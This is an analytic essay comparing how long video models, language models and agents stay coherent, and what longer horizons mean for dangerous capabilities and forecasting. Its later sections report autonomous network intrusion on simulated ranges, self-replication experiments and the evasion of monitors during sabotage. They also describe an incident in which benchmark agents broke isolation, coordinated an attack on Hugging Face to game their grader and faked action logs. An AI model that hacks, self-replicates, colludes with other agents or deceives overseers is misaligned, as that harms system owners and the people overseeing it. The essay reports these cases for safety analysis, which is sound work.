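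Doubling times still depend on the failure criterion. In the same set of video models, the half-life for picture quality could be growing quickly while the half-life for scene memory hardly changes, so a fair comparison would report both.

Doubling times can also depend on the unit. They are the same in seconds and frames, because the number of frames is proportional to the number of seconds. But suppose a software task with twice as many steps takes a person four times as long, because large programs are harder to understand. An agent whose half-life in steps doubles every eight months would then have a human-time horizon that doubles every four months. METR's 3.6 months is a doubling time in human working time, so comparing it directly with growth in seconds of video could overstate how fast agents are improving.

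## Is this one bottleneck or several?

If a single weakness limits video models, language models and agents, a fix found for one should help the others, and the length over which they stay coherent should grow at related rates in all three. If there are several weaknesses, most fixes should help only the type of system they were developed for, and growth rates can differ widely.

Checking whether the same remedies work for video models, language models and agents is a better test of a shared cause than comparing how fast their coherence horizons grow. Growth rates could differ even with a shared cause, because developers may spend far more on one medium than on another. They could also match without a shared cause, since more computing power helps almost everything. For forecasting, though, growth rates matter more, whatever the causes are.

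### Training on a model's own output

The case for one bottleneck starts from the fact that all three systems run on their own earlier output, and training on that output helps in each. Robotics has DAgger, video has self-rollout methods such as Self Forcing, and agents have reinforcement learning. In all of these, the learner practices in situations that its own behavior has produced. What it learns from them differs a lot:

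| Method | Source of correction | What the learner finds out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | An expert | The right action in each situation | The expert's time, and mistakes nobody can undo |
| Self-rollout training for video | A larger model or real footage | How its frames should change to look more realistic | The cost of long rollouts, and the larger model's own limits |
| Reinforcement learning for agents | A score, often only pass or fail | How well the whole run went | Few successes, and many actions that might deserve the credit |

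DAgger trains a driving model on the action it should have taken, such as steering left, while an agent that fails a 50-step task may receive only the signal that it failed. But the agent can discover a solution that no expert showed it, whereas a video model trained to match a larger model will struggle to surpass it.

Many developers of video models have adopted self-rollout training. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses Self Forcing in a driving simulator, and *Astrolabe* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to video models of this kind, so methods cross between media. This overlap in methods is only modest evidence that the failures share a cause, because practicing under the conditions of use helps with almost any skill. Reinforcement learning also rewards success at the task, so an agent may improve for reasons unrelated to seeing its own mistakes.

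A remedy can also depend on a property of its medium. BAgger adapts DAgger to video by playing drifting videos backwards, which works because, as Po and colleagues assume, a reversed video is still plausible. The same method wouldn't work for text or agents, because a paragraph read backwards isn't plausible and an agent can't learn to restore a deleted backup from a reversed log of deleting it.

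There is better evidence that two simpler remedies work across different kinds of model. One is to keep some uncorrupted information available to the model. Keeping the opening frames roughly halved drift in one set of video tests. A reminder of the true count corrected Serval's bookkeeping model within two steps, and GPT-4o recovered part of its lost score when the user repeated all the facts.

The other is to use fewer steps that each depend on the last. DiffDreamer, an earlier system for flying a camera into a photograph, predicted a distant future image first and then filled in the frames between, according to *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, a blog post by one of its developers. Agents get a similar benefit from subgoals, but *StructRL* (2026) found that dividing a robot's task into more subtasks helped at first and then hurt, with proportionally larger losses on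 longer tasks.

### When length alone destabilizes training

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho et al., 2026, accepted at ICML) compares training on tasks that have the same decision rules and require the same kind of reasoning, but differ in the number of actions needed. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make reinforcement learning severely unstable.

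The study mainly used Qwen3-1.7B and varied length by changing the number of empty cells in a 9×9 Sudoku, according to labindex's summary. Another summary, WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), puts the collapse at 20 to 30 empty cells. The control isn't perfect, because a board with more empty cells also starts with fewer clues, but using the same solving techniques throughout removes much of the difference.

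Kim and colleagues blame two problems. The first is that an agent rarely finds a complete solution to a long task by chance. If an agent gets each move right 90% of the time and tries each puzzle eight times, at least one attempt succeeds on 97% of 10-move puzzles, 29% of 30-move puzzles and 7% of 45-move puzzles. A method that learns by comparing attempts learns nothing from a puzzle when all eight fail.

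The other problem is credit assignment, or working out which actions caused success or failure. When an agent makes 29 good moves and one bad one, a single failing score can count against all 30.

Both problems eased when Kim and colleagues reduced the number of decisions by letting the agent take several actions at once or dividing the goal into subgoals. Filling three cells in one turn doesn't by itself make a correct solution more likely, because the model still has to get all three right. But the credit for a solution is then divided among 10 decisions instead of 30. When the researchers lengthened the sequences again during training, training eventually collapsed, according to labindex. This makes it more likely that length was the cause.

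A separate experiment gives success rates for a similar test. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells, with a reward only for a complete solution:

| Training method | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| GRPO (the better of two settings) | 85% | 68% | 41% |
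| Evolution strategies | 90% | 63% | 53% |

PPO relies on a second model to estimate how promising each position is. On the longest puzzles, that model never learned to make reliable estimates, and training destroyed the ability the agent already had. GRPO compares eight attempts at the same puzzle. Evolution strategies make random changes to the model's weights, have each altered model play whole games, and move the weights toward the versions that did best. They therefore don't need to work out how much each move contributed to the result.

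Evolution strategies led at 15 cells by four puzzles out of 32, so the lead may not replicate. PPO's collapse is harder to dismiss. But GRPO quadrupled the success rate on the same puzzles, so length made training unstable with PPO but did not prevent training altogether.

Other work on language models and agents supports the same conclusion. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that training directly on long tasks needs exponentially more data as the horizon grows, and that starting with short tasks avoids this. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when the reward depended on final success, compared with about 95% under the method it proposes. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with a small budget of tool calls and gradually raises it to 75 turns. When training used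 the full budget from the start, agents in early runs often took long stretches of poor actions after going off track.

This is good evidence for part of Ngo's argument, that long tasks are hard because training on them is hard. It's not evidence that errors compound when a trained agent runs. It also applies less well to video models, because self-rollout training gives them information about every frame. Long rollouts are still hard to train video models on, but for different reasons. They take a lot of compute, and the larger model that Self Forcing learns from works with only about five seconds of context. The blog post on error accumulation also points out that the errors in a 30-second video may be of different kinds from those in Self Forcing's five-second training rollouts.

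### Does practice on short tasks carry over to long ones?

If skills learned on short tasks carried over to longer ones, the difficulty of training on long tasks would matter less. Kim and colleagues found that models trained with fewer decisions did better on longer versions of the task. According to WisPaper, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a very different result for the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B. After learning from correct examples of four-step tasks, the model completed every four-step task, 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. The researchers also tested it with a correct history at every step, so its own earlier errors couldn't affect its choices. The share of actions it chose correctly still fell, from 100% on four-step tasks to 69% on eight-step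 tasks and 50% on 16-step tasks.

The tasks and training methods differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. The longer tasks in the second study also had more accumulated material to read, and training directly on longer tasks improved the results. Similarly, the quality of video models trained on their own rollouts tends to fall once a video runs past the length they were trained on. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in video generation, describes this kind of training as the most direct way to narrow the gap between training and use, but lists short training rollouts among the reasons some of the gap remains.

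### Do tokens round errors away?

The best-known argument for separate causes is that language models and video models produce different kinds of output. A language model picks its output from a fixed vocabulary, so a slight disturbance in its calculations as it writes "1876" usually doesn't change the text, and the next step receives a clean input. A video model outputs continuous values, so it passes small errors, such as a faint orange tint, on to the next chunk.

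Rounding after each step removes small errors but can enlarge bigger ones. Suppose the right answer is always 0, and each step adds the same error to the previous result. If the error is 0.1, a continuous system is off by 10 after 100 steps, while a system that rounds to the nearest whole number after each step is still at 0. If the error is 0.6, the continuous system is off by 60 and the rounding system by 100, because it rounds up every time.

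This would explain why a long text usually stays grammatical while its facts go wrong. It also suggests that some remedies can't transfer from video to text. Clean Forcing, for example, can't because it relies on the errors in a video tending to go in the same direction, and a single wrong birth year has no such direction.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) provides a fairly direct test with models that predict planetary orbits. A model that used continuous coordinates received 50 points of an orbit and generated the next 50. Its first errors were small, but they grew so quickly that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The study describes a fixed vocabulary of positions as a form of "error correction". However, adding a moderate amount of noise during training also made the continuous predictions much more accurate, so drift isn't inevitable with continuous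 output.

The evidence from robotics is more mixed. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026), robot controllers that chose from a fixed set of values did better than ones that predicted continuous values. But the discrete controllers chose each value separately, so the choices weren't always consistent with each other. In *ViPRA* (2025), small changes in a prediction could switch a controller of this type from one value to the next, and the resulting jumps triggered a robot arm's emergency brake.

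Some researchers reach the opposite conclusion. According to *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026), errors grow exponentially in models that generate images as discrete tokens, while in flow matching, a continuous method closely related to diffusion, they grow only linearly with the number of steps. But the flow-matching steps seem to be the passes that produce a single sample, not the successive chunks of a long video. If so, we can learn little about drift from the comparison.

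I think the argument from rounding is right about small numerical errors but overstated as an explanation of why text stays coherent for longer than video. The blog post on error accumulation gives a second reason that may matter just as much. Language models have trained on so much text, including bad and unusual text, that they can continue even gibberish with something vaguely coherent. Video models have seen a narrower range of inputs. The post reports that, during work on FramePack, errors built up less when the prompt described something very common in the training data, such as a walk through a city.

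### Limits that compounding doesn't cover

An agent that writes code can run it and read the error messages, but a video model has no equally reliable way to check its output. Software can measure whether a frame is sharp, but it can't determine for certain whether the woman who walks back into a room is the same one who left. Wang and colleagues found that agents often ignore the feedback they get, but better training could teach them to use it.

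Language models and agents can also leave state tracking to an external tool. *When extended reasoning fails* compares the states a model reports while working on a problem with the states its own sequence of operations would produce. As the number of operations grows, the model increasingly reports states that don't exist. The paper recommends switching to an exact tool, such as a program, once a problem reaches somewhere between 19 and 31 operations.

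Some video systems have a rough equivalent. *GeoStream* (2026) keeps a 3D record of the scene outside the video model, which helps it follow precise camera movements. But the system updates that record from the frames it generates, so a distorted wall can enter the record and then guide later frames. GeoStream therefore has to train the model on both flawed frames and flawed guidance from the record. A program that tracks the state of a puzzle doesn't have this problem as long as it is given the right moves.

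Gangwar reports that Google's language model Gemini 3.8 Flash divides a complex prompt into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes. Gemini thus acts as a kind of checker, a remedy also used for agents, which weakens the claim that video can't have feedback. It probably helps more with making the right events happen than with keeping a wall's texture consistent, and Google hasn't published how much it contributes.

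Memory is a separate limit because a model can forget what a room looked like without having made any earlier mistake. *PrimeSim* (2026), a video model that simulates robots, first trains on its own output within short clips, then needs a further stage with longer rollouts and a lasting memory. In tests by Xu and colleagues, memory of the scene also failed well before response to the controls did. Fixing compounding errors would leave much of the memory problem unsolved.

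Goal drift is further still from anything in video, and a method that keeps colors stable has nothing to offer there.

The evidence favors a shared mechanism but several bottlenecks. In video models, language models and agents, flawed input leads to flawed output, and restoring clean information helps. Once developers reduce that problem, each kind of system seems to have a different limit: memory of the scene in generated worlds, recall of early facts in long stories, and judgment or the use of feedback in agents.

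### Do coherent lengths grow together?

METR's latest estimate is that software horizons double every 3.6 months. The length of time that generated worlds stay consistent seems to be growing far more slowly. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, which is double Genie 3's limit. Google released the two models almost 15 months apart, and software horizons would grow about 17-fold in that time at METR's rate.

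That comparison depends almost entirely on which figures we choose. Google DeepMind (2024) said that Genie 2 kept a world consistent "for up to a minute", the same as the supposed limit of its successor. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* calls Genie 2's 60 seconds a theoretical limit and reports that the model often went wrong much earlier. It also reports DeepMind's statement that Genie 3 could run for several minutes before artifacts appeared. Combining these with the figures for memory gives almost any growth rate:

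| Comparison | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 to Genie 3, memory of places out of view | 10 seconds to 1 minute | 3 months |
| Genie 2 to Genie 4, if its two minutes are memory | 10 seconds to 2 minutes | 6 months |
| Genie 3 to Genie 4, reported limits | 1 minute to 2 minutes | 15 months |
| Genie 2 to Genie 4, advertised maximum | 1 minute to 2 minutes | 23 months |
| Genie 3's time before artifacts to Genie 4's limit | Several minutes to 2 minutes | No growth |

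The rate in the first row is slightly faster than METR's for software, and the last row suggests that coherence got worse. An "up to" figure describes a good run, unlike METR's 50% horizon, and companies choose which figures to publish. Genie 4 also generates sound and more realistic movement, so two minutes of its output may be harder to keep consistent than two minutes of Genie 3's. These figures therefore can't establish that generated worlds are improving more slowly than software agents, though that may well be true.

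Informal evidence suggests that scale helps video models stay coherent. According to the blog post on error accumulation, members of the team behind a prestigious world model had barely paid attention to the problem because it hardly seemed to arise at their scale, and the best commercial models now go much longer before the picture collapses. If that is right, video and text could improve together simply because both get more data and computing power. But this is one person's account of private conversations, and most published studies can't confirm it because they use small open models.

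Even a reliable difference in growth rates wouldn't prove that the causes differ. In METR's 2025 comparison, AI improved far faster at contest mathematics than Tesla's software did at driving, but that alone doesn't explain why each system fails. A difference would still matter for forecasting, because an extra minute of stable video would then be weak evidence of how much longer an agent can work.

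No published study appears to measure coherent length in more than one medium for related models. Chu and colleagues survey more than 400 works and warn that researchers who mean different things by "world model" can report progress that isn't comparable. They offer a way to classify systems but don't provide a benchmark.

Models that generate both text and video would be a good way to test whether the bottleneck is shared. Researchers could measure the half-life of stories, videos and agent work across several generations of one such model family, and see whether all three increase together. They could then train one version to recover from its own errors only in video. If its stories and agent work also stayed coherent for longer, that would be much better evidence for a shared bottleneck than finding that the three fail in similar ways.

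## Which dangerous capabilities depend on long coherent action?

An increase in how long AI systems can stay coherent matters a great deal for dangerous uses that take weeks of connected work, but hardly at all for those that take a single reply.

A model needs to stay coherent only briefly to answer a dangerous technical question, because it writes one reply and the person who asked does the rest. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports on tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. A novice may work in a laboratory for weeks, but a model that helps with one question at a time doesn't have to stay coherent for that long.

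Persuading somebody in one conversation takes perhaps ten or twenty consistent replies. Laban and colleagues found that models can lose track of facts over several messages, but a persuader mostly needs to keep its own claims consistent for a few minutes. If models become more dangerous at persuasion, a longer horizon probably won't be the main reason.

### Breaking into a network

Network intrusion is the dangerous capability with the best evidence on how long an agent must act coherently. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, where the agent attempts a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The steps depend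 on one another, so an agent that gets stuck on one can't finish the attack.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A later version of Mythos Preview completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

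If every step were equally hard, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would require getting each step right 96.3% of the time, and finishing 6 in 10 would require 98.4%. So a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks.

The steps aren't equally hard, though. The later version of Mythos Preview also attempted Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, and finished 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower has 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so the same arithmetic gives 84% per step. The short attack was harder than the long one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

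It is also hard to tell why an agent stops where it does. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a stall may mean the model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step, or that it can't sustain a long plan. A longer horizon would help only with the second problem.

AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

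Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that is far above zero. Fewer random slips could explain the change only if errors fell steeply. On a task of 100 equal steps, a model that almost never finishes would have to cut its errors 50-fold, from about 95% accuracy per step to 99.9%, to finish 90% of the time. It seems more likely that the newer models can do something that Sol couldn't do at all.

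The Zero Energy result also has large caveats. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The same agent would have a much shorter half-life against a security team, because a noisy mistake that it could recover from in an undefended simulation may end the attack on a defended network.

For narrower tasks, AISI calculates time horizons as METR does, but at 80% success. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, so AISI can no longer use these tests to find that model's limit.

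### Self-replication

An AI model that copies itself onto other people's computers would be hard to shut down, because somebody would have to find every copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of copying as a chain of eight milestones. The first four end with control of a vulnerable server, and the last four with a working copy of a model running on it.

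| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. The Claude and GPT models copied an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, because they have no access to their own weights. Each server had one easily exploited weakness and no defenses.

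Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of its runs. It gained control of the server in 64%, but the next stage found the model's files in only 26%. The researchers had split the work between two agents so that neither would fill its context window. The first agent broke in, then started the second to do the copying. The largest single drop came at this hand-off, so dividing a long task into shorter ones can create a new point of failure.

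The copies can also attack other machines. In one demonstration, a smaller Qwen model spread from Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. Air and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-122B succeeded at the first three links of such a chain 19%, 9% and 6% of the time. If those chances are independent, all three links would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

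But a replicating program doesn't need to succeed every time. If each copy makes ten attempts and each attempt works 19% of the time, each copy leaves 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of copies grows even though most attempts fail. The chain of copies can be very long even if each copy stays coherent for only an hour or two.

A model probably needs a longer horizon to keep a copy of itself running than to make one. AISI's *RepliBench* has 86 separate tasks, which cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running for long periods. AISI reasons that a model that can't do them all probably can't replicate, but doesn't claim that a model that passes them all can. In tests from late 2025, AISI found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings.

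*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found conflicting evidence in two studies from 2025. Neither showed a model replicating for a sustained period against realistic obstacles, such as the need to acquire resources and avoid detection. The experiments by Air and colleagues fill part of this gap, since their agents had to break into a server first. But the experiments don't show that a copy could keep itself running once the server's owner noticed it.

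### Automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Researchers usually use the result of one experiment to choose the next, so a wrong conclusion in the first week can waste the following month. Nobody seems to have a good count of the dependent steps in a typical project.

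Agents can speed up a lot of AI research without staying coherent for a month. A human researcher can choose the question, give an agent a day's programming, check the result and choose the next experiment. An agent has to stay coherent throughout the project only when no person makes those choices. In that case, poor judgment may limit the agent more than incoherence, since METR found recent models much weaker at open-ended research tasks than at checkable ones.

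Evidence is also scarcest for the stages that connect one experiment to the next. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and place much less emphasis on choosing research ideas.

The danger from automated research is mostly indirect. It could lead to harmful capabilities sooner, before anyone has defenses against them, and it could produce more code and decisions than people can review. Agents that work for a day at a time could cause both problems, if there are enough of them.

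### Sabotage and concealment

An agent may be able to sabotage a program with a single edit, and if the flaw looks like an ordinary bug, the agent needs to do nothing more to hide it. In a campaign that lasts for weeks, however, the agent has to keep its explanations, logs and behavior consistent with one another as new evidence keeps appearing.

The formula pⁿ from the simplest model of compounding errors fits misbehavior that must go undetected fairly well, because an agent can't easily undo being caught. If monitors have a 2% chance of catching the agent each day, it has a 55% chance of going undetected for 30 days. If the daily chance of being caught is 5%, that falls to 21%. Better monitoring therefore shortens the horizon over which an agent can misbehave, even if its capabilities don't change.

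SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that in METR's 2026 review of AI companies' internal agents, the agents could secretly start limited unauthorized deployments, but these didn't withstand thorough investigation. OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and alert its user. When the company replayed a small set of past cases of misbehavior, the monitor caught considerably more than earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity.

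This evidence is biased because investigators can only describe the concealment they found, so an agent that successfully hid something for six weeks would not appear in it.

### Substitutes for one long run

If a task is too long for an agent to complete reliably, the simplest remedy is to try again. An agent that completes 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Retrying works well for intrusion in a simulation, where failure has few consequences and success is obvious. It works poorly for concealment, because the first failure may alert everybody, and for research if nobody can tell which of 100 results is right.

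A person can also make up for an agent's lack of long-horizon coherence. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes attacks in which AI carries out much of the intrusion and people step in only at critical decision points. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has some interest in the threat looking serious, but the arrangement is plausible. If a criminal checks on an agent every two hours and restarts it when it gets stuck, the agent needs a horizon of about two hours, however long the whole attack takes.

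Many agents with shared notes are a third substitute, and the best example so far is a break-in during July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate on a message board. About 700 of them joined a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark graded them so they could cheat.

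Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in a very long run. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Their findings stayed on the message board after their runs ended, so other agents could continue the project.

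The group still relied partly on long-running agents, and transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with cheating, so the agents had less reason to continue. The agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

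The agents also weren't very good at hiding what they did. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agent's actions, but the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators saw no agent succeed in erasing earlier evidence, though they couldn't rule it out. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they worry this made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

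Even with that discount, the incident is a problem for anyone who uses a single agent's horizon as a safety limit, because testing one agent alone can't measure what several hundred agents can do when they read each other's notes.

### Will failures on long tasks be erratic?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) predicts that when advanced AI fails on long, hard tasks, it will usually act inconsistently rather than steadily pursue a wrong goal. If this is right, future AI disasters will look more like industrial accidents than plots, and an AI is less likely to carry out a weeks-long campaign of sabotage.

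They ran each task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is how much its behavior differs from one run to another:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors all come from differences between runs.

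Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were more inconsistent than shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

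Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

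Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

Error-incoherence differs from losing track of the task within a run. An agent could follow a sensible plan from start to finish in every run and still score high on error-incoherence if it chose a different plan each time and the results differed.

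The measure also gives odd results on coding tasks, where each test of the code either passes or fails. If a test passes with probability p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A test that the agent passes 90% of the time counts as 90% incoherent, and a test it always fails counts as perfectly coherent. A better model can therefore look more incoherent just because it fails less often. This probably doesn't explain the effect of length, since longer and shorter attempts at the same task had similar scores.

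A more serious objection is that these tasks gave the models little reason to pursue a wrong goal. Each task had a known target, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none meaningfully rewarded the wrong behavior. They accept that consistent errors could dominate as models improve if training does reward the wrong behavior, so they recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers intended.

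The Hugging Face attack looks like that exception. Hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted aim for days, and any one agent's erratic behavior mattered less because the others could carry on. The attack doesn't refute the finding about variance, which concerns single models on ordinary tasks, but it makes it hard to believe that failures over long horizons will generally be incoherent and harmless.

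Even if most failures are erratic, this is little reassurance about attacks that a person directs, because the attacker can discard 99 incoherent runs and use the one that worked.

### What safety frameworks require

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

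These thresholds apply to three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy is only a research category, meaning that OpenAI thinks it could lead to severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Self-replication is also a research category and doesn't delay a release, according to Air and colleagues.

Autonomy still counts as part of the other categories. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model, Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, the first time a model had received that rating. It means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The ability to work over a long horizon therefore counts toward the cybersecurity threshold, although it is not treated as a danger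 in itself.

These categories may change, because OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic has also given self-replication less weight over time. Its policy first treated the ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then from 2024 as a checkpoint that didn't require them. Air and colleagues report that the 2026 version drops it from the thresholds for those safeguards. In their tests, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% between May 2025 and February 2026. The change may be justified, because a model that could spread across defended networks would probably cross a cybersecurity threshold first. That justification would be weaker if the model copied itself to badly defended machines, which take much less skill to enter.

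Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for AI research at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also had thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research. Defining a threshold by a job avoids choosing a number of hours, but evaluators still have to decide how many attempts and cooperating agents to allow, and how much human help. An agent that fails the job alone might pass if a colleague restarts it every morning.

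## Has growth in coherent length been a useful forecasting signal?

Nearly every measure of AI ability has risen since 2023, so a rise alone is not a useful warning. A good signal changes early enough for people to act before the danger arrives. It is more informative about the danger than a general measure of AI progress would be, and companies can't easily inflate it. It also keeps working as models improve, since people most need warning about the strongest ones.

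Only the time horizon of software agents has a forecasting record long enough to test in this way. Nobody seems to have published forecasts of danger based on how long generated videos or stories stay coherent.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon on software tasks at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called these forecasts "much too conservative". METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the best horizon would exceed 100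 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November figure, up to 27 hours for public models, is much closer to the January forecast than to the correction. The comparison is loose, because Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like those in METR's old suite, and the 27 hours comes from new, harder ones. The same models might have scored higher on the old kind of task, but METR didn't have enough long ones to tell. Even if 100 hours was too high, it was only off by about seven months, the time models would take to get from 27 hours to 100 at a doubling every 3.6 months.

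METR's own early extrapolation was too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended the seven-month doubling trend and projected that agents would handle month-long projects by about the end of the decade. Starting from one hour in March 2025, that trend gives about 7 hours in November 2026. Agents had reached 27 hours by then, about 13 months ahead of the trend, which doesn't reach that level until December 2027.

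Horizon measurements have also shown that one forecast was too fast. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that some people expected a big increase in reinforcement learning to bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, but by much less than the forecast required.

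The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has relied on the horizon more than most. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when that AI would arrive. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in the method. By November the group had moved its dates again and was forecasting a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast this milestone for 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

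| Forecast as of | Milestone | Median or central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: 2027 |

The horizon data drove much of the change in the April forecast, but not all of it. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. This is a reasonable way to update, but it means the forecast depended on his judgment of the model as well as on the horizon data.

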